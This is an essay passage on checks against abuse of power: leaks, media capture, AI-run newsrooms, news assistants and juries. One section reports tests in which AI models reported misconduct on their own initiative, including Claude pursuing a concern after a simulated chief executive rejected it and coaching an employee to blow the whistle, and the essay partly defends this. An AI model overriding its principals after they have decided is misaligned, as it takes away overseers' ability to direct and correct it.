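| Financial analysts | 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets | 7% |

No group found more than about a sixth of the frauds. The groups also had different motives and sources of information, so a nurse or a reporter could still catch a company that had deceived its auditors. Employees came across evidence in their ordinary work, while short sellers had to search for it in financial reports. Media outlets exposed mostly the biggest frauds, and their share rises to 24% when cases are weighted by the resulting fines and settlements.

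Money made employees more willing to speak. The False Claims Act lets people who report a fraud against the US government collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. Most whistleblowers had much less to gain, and 82% of the employees whose names became public said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those who stayed quiet while a client committed one.

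Like Grimes's figures, these leave out frauds that nobody discovered. Government officials also have weaker incentives to report wrongdoing than healthcare employees do. The False Claims Act rewards people for exposing companies that cheat the government, so it offers little to an official who exposes the government's own abuses.

### Why governments put up with leaks

American officials constantly leak to the press, although they can be imprisoned for it. From the passage of the Espionage Act in 1917 to 2013, the federal government brought only about a dozen criminal cases over such leaks, eight of them under President Obama. The usual explanation is that investigators struggle to identify the source and that a trial might reveal more secrets.

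In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) argues from interviews and government records that senior officials also tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. They often give reporters information anonymously themselves, with full or partial permission. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers could assume that any remaining anonymous story came from the White House. Leaks also reassure Congress and the press that they will hear about secret programmes, and help officials in one agency learn what another is doing. Superiors can discipline leakers informally instead of prosecuting them.

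Sagar (2013), a political scientist, replied that Pozen underestimates the legal and technological obstacles to stopping leaks and the political damage from trying. If leaks continue mainly because culprits are hard to find, better surveillance could end many of them, but if leaders want some leaks, they may allow those to continue even when they could identify every source. They have no reason, however, to tolerate a leak that could remove them from office.

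### Fewer witnesses under closer watch

Suppose an agency replaces 10,000 staff with AI systems run by 100 people. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance that a secret known to everyone there leaks within ten years falls from 33% to 0.4%. To restore the original risk, each of the 100 would have to be about 100 times as likely to leak as each of the original staff. They might well be less likely to leak than the original staff, since a ruler can choose 100 people more carefully and pay them better.

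With AI systems handling its files, the agency would also have fewer bystanders who might discover wrongdoing by chance. According to Hagen, none of the people who exposed the three scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service, and Whitehurst found fraud that others had committed in his laboratory.

Software can also monitor the remaining staff. It could record who opened each file and compare those records with later press reports. It could also give each reader a slightly different version of a document, so that a quotation in a newspaper would reveal whose copy was leaked. Human investigators have long used both methods, but software can apply them to every document with little labor.

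Some new witnesses would be engineers outside the agency who build and maintain its systems. Klein was in a similar position, because he worked for the telephone company and not for the NSA. An engineer with access to a central system might see far more than any clerk did, and could copy proof of the whole abuse instead of describing one part of it. That proof would make a leak easier to believe, but whether the secret got out would depend on the consciences of very few people.

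### Models that report abuses

An AI model might report an abuse itself. A model that processed every pension claim could detect that a ministry was rejecting opposition voters' claims, even if no clerk handled enough of them to notice. It would also have no salary to lose and no family for the ministry to threaten.

Models have already attempted such reports in tests. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi described how Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, might alert the authorities if a user told it to take initiative, gave it suitable tools and then asked it to fabricate drug trial data. Anthropic later placed several models in fictional organisations and let them find evidence of misconduct. According to The Decoder, whether they tried to report it depended heavily on how much autonomy they had and how involved the organisation's leaders were. Some tried to report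 conduct that the test described as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. The researchers suspected that the models were responding to cues, such as a company discharging something into the sea, without working out whether anyone would be harmed.

In another simulation, reported by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Claude raised a concern with a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, called this "AI out of control" even if the motives were ethical, and Anthropic described it as misaligned behaviour that needed further study and mitigation. Anthropic's reaction is understandable, because a developer can't easily train a model to override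 its superiors only when it is right. But people usually admire an employee who persists after a boss dismisses a serious concern, and mitigating the behaviour in Claude could also remove a check on Anthropic.

Even a fairly accurate model could overwhelm investigators with false reports. Suppose it reviews a million decisions a year, of which 100 are abuses, and reports 90% of the abuses and 0.1% of the innocent decisions. Investigators would receive 90 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one in 12 would be right, and investigators might stop reading the reports. A ruler could also plant forged evidence to make models report the opposition, and the same forgery would probably fool every copy of a model.

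Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose rules to limit these dangers. A machine could report wrongdoing by the organisation that made or deployed it, but only through authorised channels. Reports would normally go first to the organisation's compliance office, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator, though the machine could skip the first step in urgent cases. Someone would check each report against the evidence, and a protected file would hold the identity of whoever made it. The researchers accept that this is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing, because they think today's machines do not recognise that their own operation might be illegal. The scheme also needs an honest regulator, because if the ruler has captured the regulator, a model that follows the rules will report the abuse to the people committing it.

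### Logs as witnesses

AI systems can keep a log of every instruction they receive and everything they do in response. A complete log would be better evidence than most people's memories, and threats could not change its contents. Hagen argues, for example, that many of the Watergate crimes might never have become widely acknowledged without President Nixon's White House tapes, even though the reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein had a well-placed secret source.

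But the tapes needed human help to become evidence. Nixon could have destroyed them while almost nobody knew they existed. A former aide, Alexander Butterfield, told Senate investigators about them in July 1973, and Nixon handed over the crucial ones only after the Supreme Court ordered him to the following year. A ministry that keeps a log on its own computers could likewise delete it while almost nobody knows it exists. If the supplier holds the log instead, the ministry can't quietly delete it, but the ruler can put pressure on the supplier.

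Engineers can make tampering with the log easier to detect by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. If a court or an opposition-led committee regularly receives the latest fingerprint, the ministry can't rewrite earlier entries without being found out. The ministry could still run a second copy of the model with logging switched off, or delete the whole log, though everyone would know it had.

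Someone also has to read the log and understand it. An order to recheck 2,000 pension claims looks routine unless the reader knows that all the claimants live in opposition districts. Outsiders need a legal right to search the records, but governments will often have good reasons to refuse, because the same files contain citizens' private information. If only the ministry can search the records, the log will be most useful to it for identifying staff who have looked at the evidence.

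## Rival owners and competition for stories in the press

A clerk who copies the plan for a purge usually needs someone to publish it. If one editor turns the story down, another may take it, partly to win readers from the first. A ruler who wants to keep the plan secret must therefore silence every outlet that has the story. Each time he silences one, the story becomes more valuable to those that remain.

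### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, built a model of this problem. Several outlets have proof that a politician is bad, and each can either publish it or take a payment to keep quiet. The payment may be cash, or a favour such as a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses. Readers divide themselves equally among the outlets that publish, and if even one does, every voter finds out. The model has four quantities:

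- n is the number of outlets.
- a is what an outlet would earn from the story if nobody else published it.
- τ is what it costs the politician to give an outlet one dollar of benefit.
- r is what staying in office is worth to the politician.

If every outlet published, each would earn only a/n, so that might seem a fair price for its silence. But once all the others have taken the money, the last outlet could publish alone and earn a, so it will accept nothing less. Every outlet is in the same position, and the politician has to pay each one as if it were the only newspaper in the country. The total is nτa, and the politician captures the press if

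nτa ≤ r, or equivalently n ≤ r/(τa)

Suppose a is $10 million, τ is 2 and r is $100 million. Silencing one outlet costs $20 million, so the politician can afford to silence five outlets but not six. If each of n outlets accepted a/n instead, the total would be $20 million however many there were, and extra outlets would give no protection.

Separate ownership matters more than the number of newspapers. If two companies each own three of the six newspapers, a company that broke the story alone would still earn $10 million in total. Buying both companies' silence therefore costs $40 million, which the politician can easily afford.

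The type of owner affects how easily a government can influence a news outlet. Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the easiest to influence, unless they have protections like the BBC's, and private companies with many shareholders to be the hardest. Owners with other businesses fall in between, because a government can reward them through those businesses. Until 2003 the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's three biggest national newspapers, and it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports and from new roads.

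Across 88 countries, leaders had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the top five newspapers held more than three-quarters of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher in the countries with concentrated markets. Besley and Prat do not treat this as proof of cause, since a long-serving leader can also close newspapers or push them into the hands of allies.

In an extended version of the model, outlets differ in how much they spend on investigation. The politician then has to pay only the outlets that found the story. If two of 50 newspapers can uncover a well-hidden crime, silencing them costs $40 million in the example, and the other 48 offer no protection because they have nothing to publish.

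### Too many weak outlets

In *The Price of Silence*, Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020) changed two assumptions and found that more competition can make the press easier to capture. In their model, only some voters look for political news. The rest read one outlet for sport or gossip and learn about a scandal only if that outlet covers it, so a politician can let a few outlets publish and still win, provided at least half the voters don't find out. Profits can also rise faster than readership, for instance because of how advertising is sold.

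The table applies their formula to a country where 40% of voters look for political news and doubling an outlet's readership quadruples its profit. An outlet that everyone reads would earn 1, and staying in office is also worth 1 to the politician.

| Outlets | Outlets to silence | Price of each | Total price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Captured |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 | Captured |
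| 5 | 5 | 0.26 | 1.28 | Free |
| 6 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 | Captured |
| 12 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.31 | Captured |

With five outlets, a single one that published the story would inform the 40% of voters who follow politics and a fifth of the rest, or 52% in total. With six, it would inform exactly half, which is not a majority, so the politician can leave one outlet free to publish. Any other outlet that broke its deal would then have to share the interested readers with the free one, so it asks for much less to stay silent.

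The result depends on both changes. If most voters look for political news, the politician again has to silence every outlet. If profits are only proportional to readership, the total price does not fall towards zero as outlets multiply. There is some evidence that competition weakens newspapers. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite Julia Cagé's finding that a new competitor cut existing newspapers' revenue by about 40% and their share of hard news by 9% to 13%. In Bulgaria, where most traditional media lose money and public institutions are the biggest advertisers, every government gets favourable coverage.

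### Montesinos and the Peruvian press

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed politicians, judges and media owners and kept receipts for the bribes. He also filmed the meetings, which gave him a hold over everyone he had bribed, and over Fujimori. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare how much he paid to subvert each check on power from 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

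| Check | Monthly cost | Whom Montesinos needed |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Under $300,000 | Enough opposition members for a majority |
| Courts | About $250,000 (an estimate from incomplete records) | Three of five Supreme Court judges, and friendly judges for sensitive cases |
| Television | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to join it and five more to stay in their own parties as informants. Most politicians received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month. Channel 4, which had the largest audience, received $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 received $500,000 under a written contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. Several tabloids charged by the item, at $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

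Channel 2's majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, had been harder to deal with. He said he turned down an offer of $19 million for a veto over the channel's news, and in 1997 the channel reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government stripped the Israeli-born Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, which barred him from owning a television channel. Control of the courts then made it easier to capture the press, because a compliant judge handed control of the channel to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos.

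Montesinos left one channel unbribed, a cable service called Channel N that had only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that the same family had controlled since 1898. He may have thought the channel too small to matter, or its owners impossible to bribe. He dismissed *El Comercio* itself because it printed only 80,000 copies. When only Channel N showed an opposition candidate's press conference, Montesinos boasted that it had "never existed".

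On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, showed reporters a video of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Nobody knows how the tape left Montesinos's office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and the other channels then broadcast it too. They may have decided that too many people already knew. Montesinos also had much less reason to keep paying for silence once the secret was out. On 16 September Fujimori announced new elections. In November he fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

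Both models explain part of this. Montesinos left a small outlet, Channel N, free, as Trombetta and Rossignoli would predict, and it then informed the whole country, as in Besley and Prat's model. Channel N's earlier reports did not have this effect. The tape was much harder to dismiss than a press conference, and it came only months after an election that many people believed Fujimori had rigged.

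### Does the highest price mark the strongest check?

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on Fujimori's government because it cost the most to buy. But the price may have been high because the channels' owners were rich, and $10,000 a month would hardly have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were deep in debt, which made their owners more willing to sell. Debt could also have raised the price, though, because an owner who owes millions needs millions.

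Their better answer is that a politician or judge who asked for too much was easy to replace, while a big television channel was not. This explains the difference in price, but it also makes a larger bribe weaker evidence of a stronger check. A majority in Congress may have been worth far more to Montesinos than the $300,000 he paid for it. Another reason judges were cheap is that Fujimori had already moved most of them into provisional posts, from which the government could dismiss them. A bribe is only a minimum estimate of what a check's silence was worth to the buyer, and the full value can be much higher.

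Bribe prices also leave out anyone who refused to sell. Channel N received nothing, so a ranking by bribes would put it last, yet it did more damage to the government than any channel Montesinos paid. The way the government fell is better evidence of television's importance than the receipts. McMillan and Zoido argue that television tells people about an abuse and shows them that everyone else has heard about it too, which makes it safer to protest. Judges and legislators who stayed honest had little chance of reaching the public while Montesinos had the main channels under contract.

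### Mergers and coverage

American television is moving towards fewer owners. In October 2026 Paramount completed a $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery that put CBS News and CNN under one company, Skydance (CBS News, *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance*). Skydance has promised to keep the two newsrooms editorially independent (Katz, 2026, *CNN and CBS News Will Stay Separate Under Skydance*), and a new editorial board will oversee that independence (Free Press Journal, *CNN Enters A New Era Under Skydance*). In Besley and Prat's model, such a promise matters only if the owner can't break it, however much the government offers.

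Governments can also offer media owners approval for mergers. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that President Trump had brought over CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. About three weeks later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, approved Paramount's sale to Skydance. Paramount said the two matters were unrelated.

The FCC has since given itself more discretion. Its rules barred any company from owning stations that together reached more than 39% of the national television audience, but from 11 January 2027 it will judge each deal separately, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The commission argues that a fixed limit blocks mergers that would serve local viewers, and says it will still reject harmful ones. But an expert quoted in *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) warned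 that the change would let the FCC's chairman shake down broadcasters. In the model's terms, τ falls when a regulator can reward an owner by approving a deal.

States can still object to mergers between station owners. Thirteen challenged the $6.2 billion merger of Nexstar and Tegna, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked it. The judge later clarified that Nexstar executives could not sit on Tegna's board, after the companies had failed to disclose that three already did, according to Law360's *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies*. An appeals court heard the case on 17 November 2026 (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*).

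The clearest evidence that owners change coverage comes from an earlier purchase. Sinclair, a large station owner with conservative leanings, bought a group of local stations in 2017. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain compared these stations' news with that of other stations in the same cities. The stations Sinclair bought gave about a quarter more time to national politics and less to local politics, and their coverage moved to the right. They also lost a few viewers, which suggests that the owner wanted these changes more than the audience did. The case shows that one purchase can change many newsrooms in the same direction, although it was not capture by a government.

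In December 2025, Bari Weiss, the new editor-in-chief at CBS, withdrew a *60 Minutes* report shortly before it was due to air. The report was about a prison in El Salvador to which the Trump administration had deported Venezuelans. Weiss said it needed more work, while its correspondent called the decision political. A Canadian broadcaster had already put the report online, so copies spread, and CBS aired it the following month.

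Skydance has owned CNN too briefly for anyone to measure the effect on coverage, but buyout offers have already set off an exodus of veteran staff from its newsrooms at CNN and CBS News ahead of expected cuts, according to Darcy (2026) in *The CBS-CNN Cashout*. The departures extend to CBS's international operations, according to Editor and Publisher's *CBS News buyouts hit foreign bureaus as Skydance reshapes staffing*. In Besley and Prat's extended model, such cuts matter even if the owner never interferes, because fewer outlets will uncover a well-hidden story.

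Having owners with opposing politics only partly solves the problem. *Competitive Media Capture* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2022) models two rival lobbies that each try to capture news outlets. Their efforts do not cancel out, because audiences learn to distrust any report that strongly favours one side, even an honest one. A ruler's supporters might therefore dismiss a true report of an abuse because an opposition outlet published it.

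### Automated newsrooms

Rival owners would still compete if AI models wrote all their articles, because an owner who published what another had suppressed would still gain readers. Automation is a bigger threat to the variety of stories that newsrooms find for themselves than to this competition.

AI-written news is already common. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the computer scientist Jenna Russell and colleagues ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged about 9% as wholly or partly AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers and within certain ownership groups. The researchers checked 100 flagged articles by hand and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. Detectors make mistakes, and two of the researchers founded the company that sells this one. AI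 use was more common in topics such as weather, where machine-written articles do little to weaken a newspaper's ability to expose wrongdoing.

Shared tools also make newsrooms less independent of one another. In a Reuters Institute survey of 1,004 British journalists, published in 2025, 56% used AI for work at least once a week, and 49% used it at least monthly for transcription or captions. A transcription company that serves many newsrooms may hold recordings of their confidential interviews, and a government could demand them all from that one company. Newspapers have shared suppliers before, since hundreds print the same news agency reports, but a reporter who relied on an agency for foreign news could still keep her own sources at the town hall.

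Those sources may be the hardest part to automate. Whoever took the Kouri tape had to find someone willing to receive it. A source who risks prison may want to meet a reporter and judge whether she would keep quiet under pressure, as some reporters have even when jailed. A model can't go to jail to protect a source, and its operator may have to give a court the record of the conversation. Some sources might still prefer a machine, particularly if they distrust local journalists or the newspaper deletes its records.

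AI could also help more newsrooms find stories. A small newspaper that could never afford to have staff read 50,000 government contracts can have an AI model read them. In Besley and Prat's extended model, cheaper investigation makes voters more likely to remove a bad politician. The gain would be smaller if every newsroom used the same AI model and so missed the same stories. AI would also be unlikely to find an abuse that officials had kept out of the public records.

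Cheap writing also makes it easier to start a news outlet. By May 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 AI-generated sites with little or no human oversight. A site that only rewrites other outlets' articles doesn't increase the number of outlets that can uncover a secret, but it could take advertising revenue from those that can, making them cheaper to buy.

### News through a few assistants

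People increasingly get news by asking an AI assistant. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of 48 countries and territories, found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news each week. These figures are more than a year old and have probably risen.

An assistant that summarises a scoop for everyone reduces what the newspaper earns from publishing it first. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. The study covered all kinds of searches, and people who saw summaries may have been asking simpler questions. But if assistants cut the value of a scoop in the earlier example from $10 million to $5 million, the cost of silencing six newspapers would fall from $120 million to $60 million,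 which the politician could afford. Payments from AI companies could make up for some of the loss, but they would also make newspapers depend on the same few customers.

Assistants also give a ruler fewer companies to pressure. If most people asked one of four assistants about the government, the ruler could leave hundreds of newspapers free and concentrate on those four. The assistants might not have to hide a story completely, because describing the evidence as disputed could be enough. Assistants can also distort the news without any pressure. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Those assistants are now out of date, and current ones may do better.

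The companies behind the assistants compete, so each has some reason to report what another leaves out. But this competition works as a check only if users notice the omission. Peruvians could switch to Channel N or hear about the tape from a neighbour who had switched. A person who asks an assistant what happened today gets a private answer, and can't easily tell what the assistant left out or what it told anyone else.

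## Juries and selection by lot

Vladimiro Montesinos could plan his bribes in advance because he knew which judges, legislators and television owners he had to win over. Juries are harder for a ruler to control because they are deliberately chosen so that nobody knows who will serve until shortly before the trial. Jurors are ordinary people with no special training or loyalty to an institution, and their independence comes almost entirely from the rules for choosing and protecting them.

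### How the rules protect jurors

Court officials draw the names of possible jurors at random from lists such as the voter roll, so a ruler can't fill a jury with supporters through appointments. Random selection also makes jurors more independent of one another, because 12 strangers rarely have the same employer, church and teachers. In the United States, lawyers for each side can then reject some of the possible jurors, which gives prosecutors a little influence over who serves.

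Trial jurors usually serve for one case, so a bribe or threat influences a single verdict, while a compliant judge may be useful for decades. Jurors also have no career in the courts, so a government can't punish them for acquitting a protester by giving them worse postings, as could happen to Japanese judges who ruled against the government.

Judges try to exclude outside influence by telling jurors not to read about the case or discuss it with anyone else. Jurors then deliberate in secret, which makes bribery riskier because the briber can't see whether a juror kept the bargain. Secrecy gives less protection where verdicts must be unanimous, since an acquittal then reveals how every juror voted.

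English judges could once punish jurors for a verdict. In 1670 two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, stood trial in London for unlawful assembly after Penn preached in the street. When the jury refused to convict, the court locked the jurors up for two nights without food. They still acquitted both men, so the court fined the jurors and jailed those who would not pay. One of them, Edward Bushel, petitioned for habeas corpus. In *Bushel's Case*, Chief Justice John Vaughan freed him and ruled that judges could not punish a jury for its verdict. He reasoned that two honest people can draw different conclusions from the same testimony, and that a jury that had to adopt the judge's view would be pointless.

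### Lots in Athens and Venice

In the fifth century BC, an Athenian juror sat in the same court all year, so a litigant could find out whom to bribe. By the 320s the Athenians assigned jurors on the morning of the trial, using a stone slab with rows of slots. Each juror had a ticket with his name on it and belonged to one of several lettered sections. An attendant put each section's tickets into a separate column of slots. An official then released black and white cubes one at a time from a tube on the side of the slab. A white cube selected a whole row of jurors, and a black one sent a row home. Those selected drew another lot to find out which court they would sit in.

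A litigant who wanted to bribe an Athenian jury would have had to pay men from the whole pool of about 6,000. If he bribed 600 of them, he could expect only about 50 on a jury of 501. Friends from the same section could not get onto a jury together by standing next to each other, because their tickets went into different rows. The Athenians also chose the attendant by lot, so that no one person could learn to cheat with the tickets.

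Venice combined lots with votes to choose its doge, the head of state. From 1268 the procedure had ten steps:

Great Council → 30 (lot) → 9 (lot) → 40 (vote) → 12 (lot) → 25 (vote) → 9 (lot) → 45 (vote) → 11 (lot) → 41 (vote) → doge (vote)

The lots made it hard for a rich family to buy the election, because nobody knew in advance who the final 41 electors would be. The votes limited the damage from an unlucky draw. If one faction got five of the first nine places, it still couldn't choose the 40 alone, because each needed seven votes. Relatives could not serve together at the same stage. But everyone in the Great Council soon came from a closed group of noble families, so the procedure protected these families from each other and did little for other Venetians.

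### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 why a group can be more reliable than its members. Suppose n jurors, an odd number, each reach the right verdict with probability p and decide independently. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the jury grows. Eleven jurors who are each right with probability 0.6 reach a correct majority about 75% of the time, and 501 such jurors almost always do. If p is below one half, a larger jury does worse.

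Eleven jurors who all copy one another are right only 60% of the time, like a single juror. Most juries fall somewhere between copying and independence. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two jurors' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

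| Correlation r | 11 jurors are worth | 501 jurors are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 501 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If r is the correlation between jurors' votes, a jury of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent jurors. An Athenian jury of 501 with a correlation of only 0.1 would therefore have been equivalent to fewer than ten.

### Shared evidence and discussion

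Jurors hear the same witnesses, so a forged letter or a lying policeman can mislead all of them at once. *Independent opinions* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) shows that jurors' independence depends on common causes, such as the evidence they all see and the ways people influence one another. According to *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List), jurors' votes depend on the evidence and not directly on whether the defendant is guilty. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence points the wrong way in one case in ten, no jury can be right more than 90% of the time.

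*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that Condorcet's two assumptions, that jurors are competent and that they are independent, are hard to satisfy together. Averaged over all cases, each juror may be right 60% of the time, but the errors cluster in cases where the evidence is misleading. Considering each case separately removes this correlation, but when the evidence is misleading, each juror will probably be wrong. If each is right with probability 0.4, a jury of eleven reaches a correct majority only 25% of the time. A government can create this situation by fabricating evidence, and adding jurors won't help unless the defence can expose the fabrication.

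Athenian jurors voted straight after the speeches, without formal discussion. Modern jurors talk first, which makes their votes less independent but lets one juror correct another's mistake. If 11 jurors were each right 60% of the time and voted separately, the majority would be right 75% of the time. If discussion raised each juror's accuracy to 80% and made them all agree, the jury would be right 80% of the time. If they all followed the most confident speaker, it would be right only 60% of the time. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the majority on the first ballot prevailed in about nine juries out of ten. Jurors who vote secretly before they talk can therefore keep much of the benefit of separate judgement.

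### Grand juries that refused to indict

American federal prosecutors need a grand jury's approval before they can try someone for a serious crime, unless the defendant waives this right. A grand jury has 16 to 23 members, and 12 must agree that there are reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime. Grand jurors have fewer protections than trial jurors. Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries* explains that they sit for months or years, hear many cases and usually hear only the prosecution's side. Grand juries almost always approve the charges. From 2007 to 2016 they refused to indict an average of 15 people a year nationwide. In 2016 they refused to indict six people and indicted about 55,000.

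On 10 February 2026, a grand jury in Washington refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress over their November 2025 video telling service members they could refuse unlawful orders. Prosecutors needed 12 votes and reportedly got none (Mediaite's *Every Single Grand Juror Rejected Trump DOJ’s Case for Indicting Dem Lawmakers*). All six lawmakers had served in the military or intelligence agencies. President Trump had called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH" (Axios' *Dems slam Trump admin after grand jury refuses to indict lawmakers*, 2026). The investigation concerned a law against interfering with the loyalty, morale or discipline of the armed forces (JURIST's *Grand jury declines to indict US lawmakers over ‘illegal orders’ video*).

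Salky (2026) points out in *Criminal Case Tracker Observations on Year One* that the public learned of the refusal only because someone told journalists. The following month, the court's chief judge ordered that a judge be told of every refusal.

By July 2026 Just Security's *Zero Evidence* had counted at least 18 publicly known grand jury refusals to indict during Trump's second term. Grand juries twice refused to indict Letitia James, the New York attorney general, who had sued Trump. They refused three times to indict Sidney Reid, whom prosecutors accused of assaulting federal officers while she filmed an immigration arrest. Prosecutors then charged Reid with a lesser offence that needed no grand jury, and a trial jury acquitted her in under two hours. In ten of 13 cases that Salky lists, trial juries also acquitted defendants charged with assaulting or obstructing immigration agents.

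Two more refusals came in Washington just before the November 2026 elections. On 27 October a grand jury refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified against Trump about the Capitol riot. Republican lawmakers had accused her of lying under oath, but it was unclear what charges prosecutors sought (Durkin Richer and Tucker, *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson*, 2026). Three days later, grand jurors refused to indict a person accused of voting in two places in 2024 (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment*, 2026).

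Eighteen refusals in about 18 months is below the old average of 15 a year, but the older figures came from Justice Department records, and the new count includes only refusals that became public. The change is clearer in Washington, where grand jurors refused to indict in at least eight cases from a surge in federal policing that had begun only in August 2025.

These refusals don't prove that jurors have become braver, because grand juries give no reasons and prosecutors may be bringing weaker cases. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, argues that grand juries used to approve nearly everything because prosecutors had already dropped the weak cases. Politics may also play a part, since about nine in ten Washington, D.C., voters chose Trump's opponent in 2024. A jury drawn at random from a one-sided population will be one-sided too, and the jurors' shared politics can push their votes in the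 same direction.

Prosecutors can also try again with another grand jury. If each one independently refuses with probability 0.9, a prosecutor who tries up to three times gets an indictment with probability 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. Independence helps the government here because each new jury gives it another chance.

In one Chicago case, prosecutors got an indictment of six protesters on the third attempt, after one prosecutor had spoken to grand jurors outside the grand jury room and excused a juror who disagreed. The government dropped the case after a judge ordered it to hand over the transcripts. In another Washington case, a federal grand jury would not indict a man for carrying a gun. Prosecutors got round the refusal by getting an indictment from the city's local grand jury, and the chief judge allowed it.

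### Juries that protected the guilty

In September 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old. A grand jury later refused to indict the men for kidnapping, although they had admitted taking Till from his relatives' home. Safe from another murder trial, they then sold their account of the killing to a magazine. Mississippi drew its jurors from the voter rolls, and registrars had kept most Black residents off those rolls. The jurors found it easier to ignore the evidence because they had no careers in the courts to protect and nobody could punish them for their verdict.

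An acquittal never puts an innocent person in prison, but it can shield officials and their allies from punishment for violence against people whom the jurors despise. A trial jury also can't act until a prosecutor brings a case, so it offers no protection when a ruler tells prosecutors to leave his supporters alone. Juries are therefore a much better check on abusive prosecutions than on other abuses. Drawing jurors from the whole population makes verdicts like those in Mississippi less likely, though it can't remove a prejudice that most of the population shares.

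### AI in the jury room

A juror who asks an AI assistant about the case brings back the outside influence that judges try to exclude. Suppose each of 11 jurors follows the same assistant with probability 0.5 and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time. If the assistant is right, each juror is right with probability 0.8, and the majority is right 98.8% of the time. If the assistant is wrong, these figures fall to 0.3 and 7.8%. For an assistant that is right with probability A,

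P = 0.988 × A + 0.078 × (1 − A)

An assistant no better than the jurors, with A = 0.6, lowers the jury's accuracy from 75% to 62%. The correlation between two jurors' errors is then 0.25, so the 11 jurors count for about as much as three independent ones. An assistant with A = 0.9 raises accuracy to 90%, and the break-even point is about A = 0.74. A good assistant could therefore improve ordinary verdicts, but if a government persuaded its maker to favour the prosecution in political cases, every jury an innocent defendant faced would get the same faulty advice. The two grand juries that refused to indict James would not have been independent checks. The company might also record what each juror asked the assistant, so deliberations would no longer be secret.

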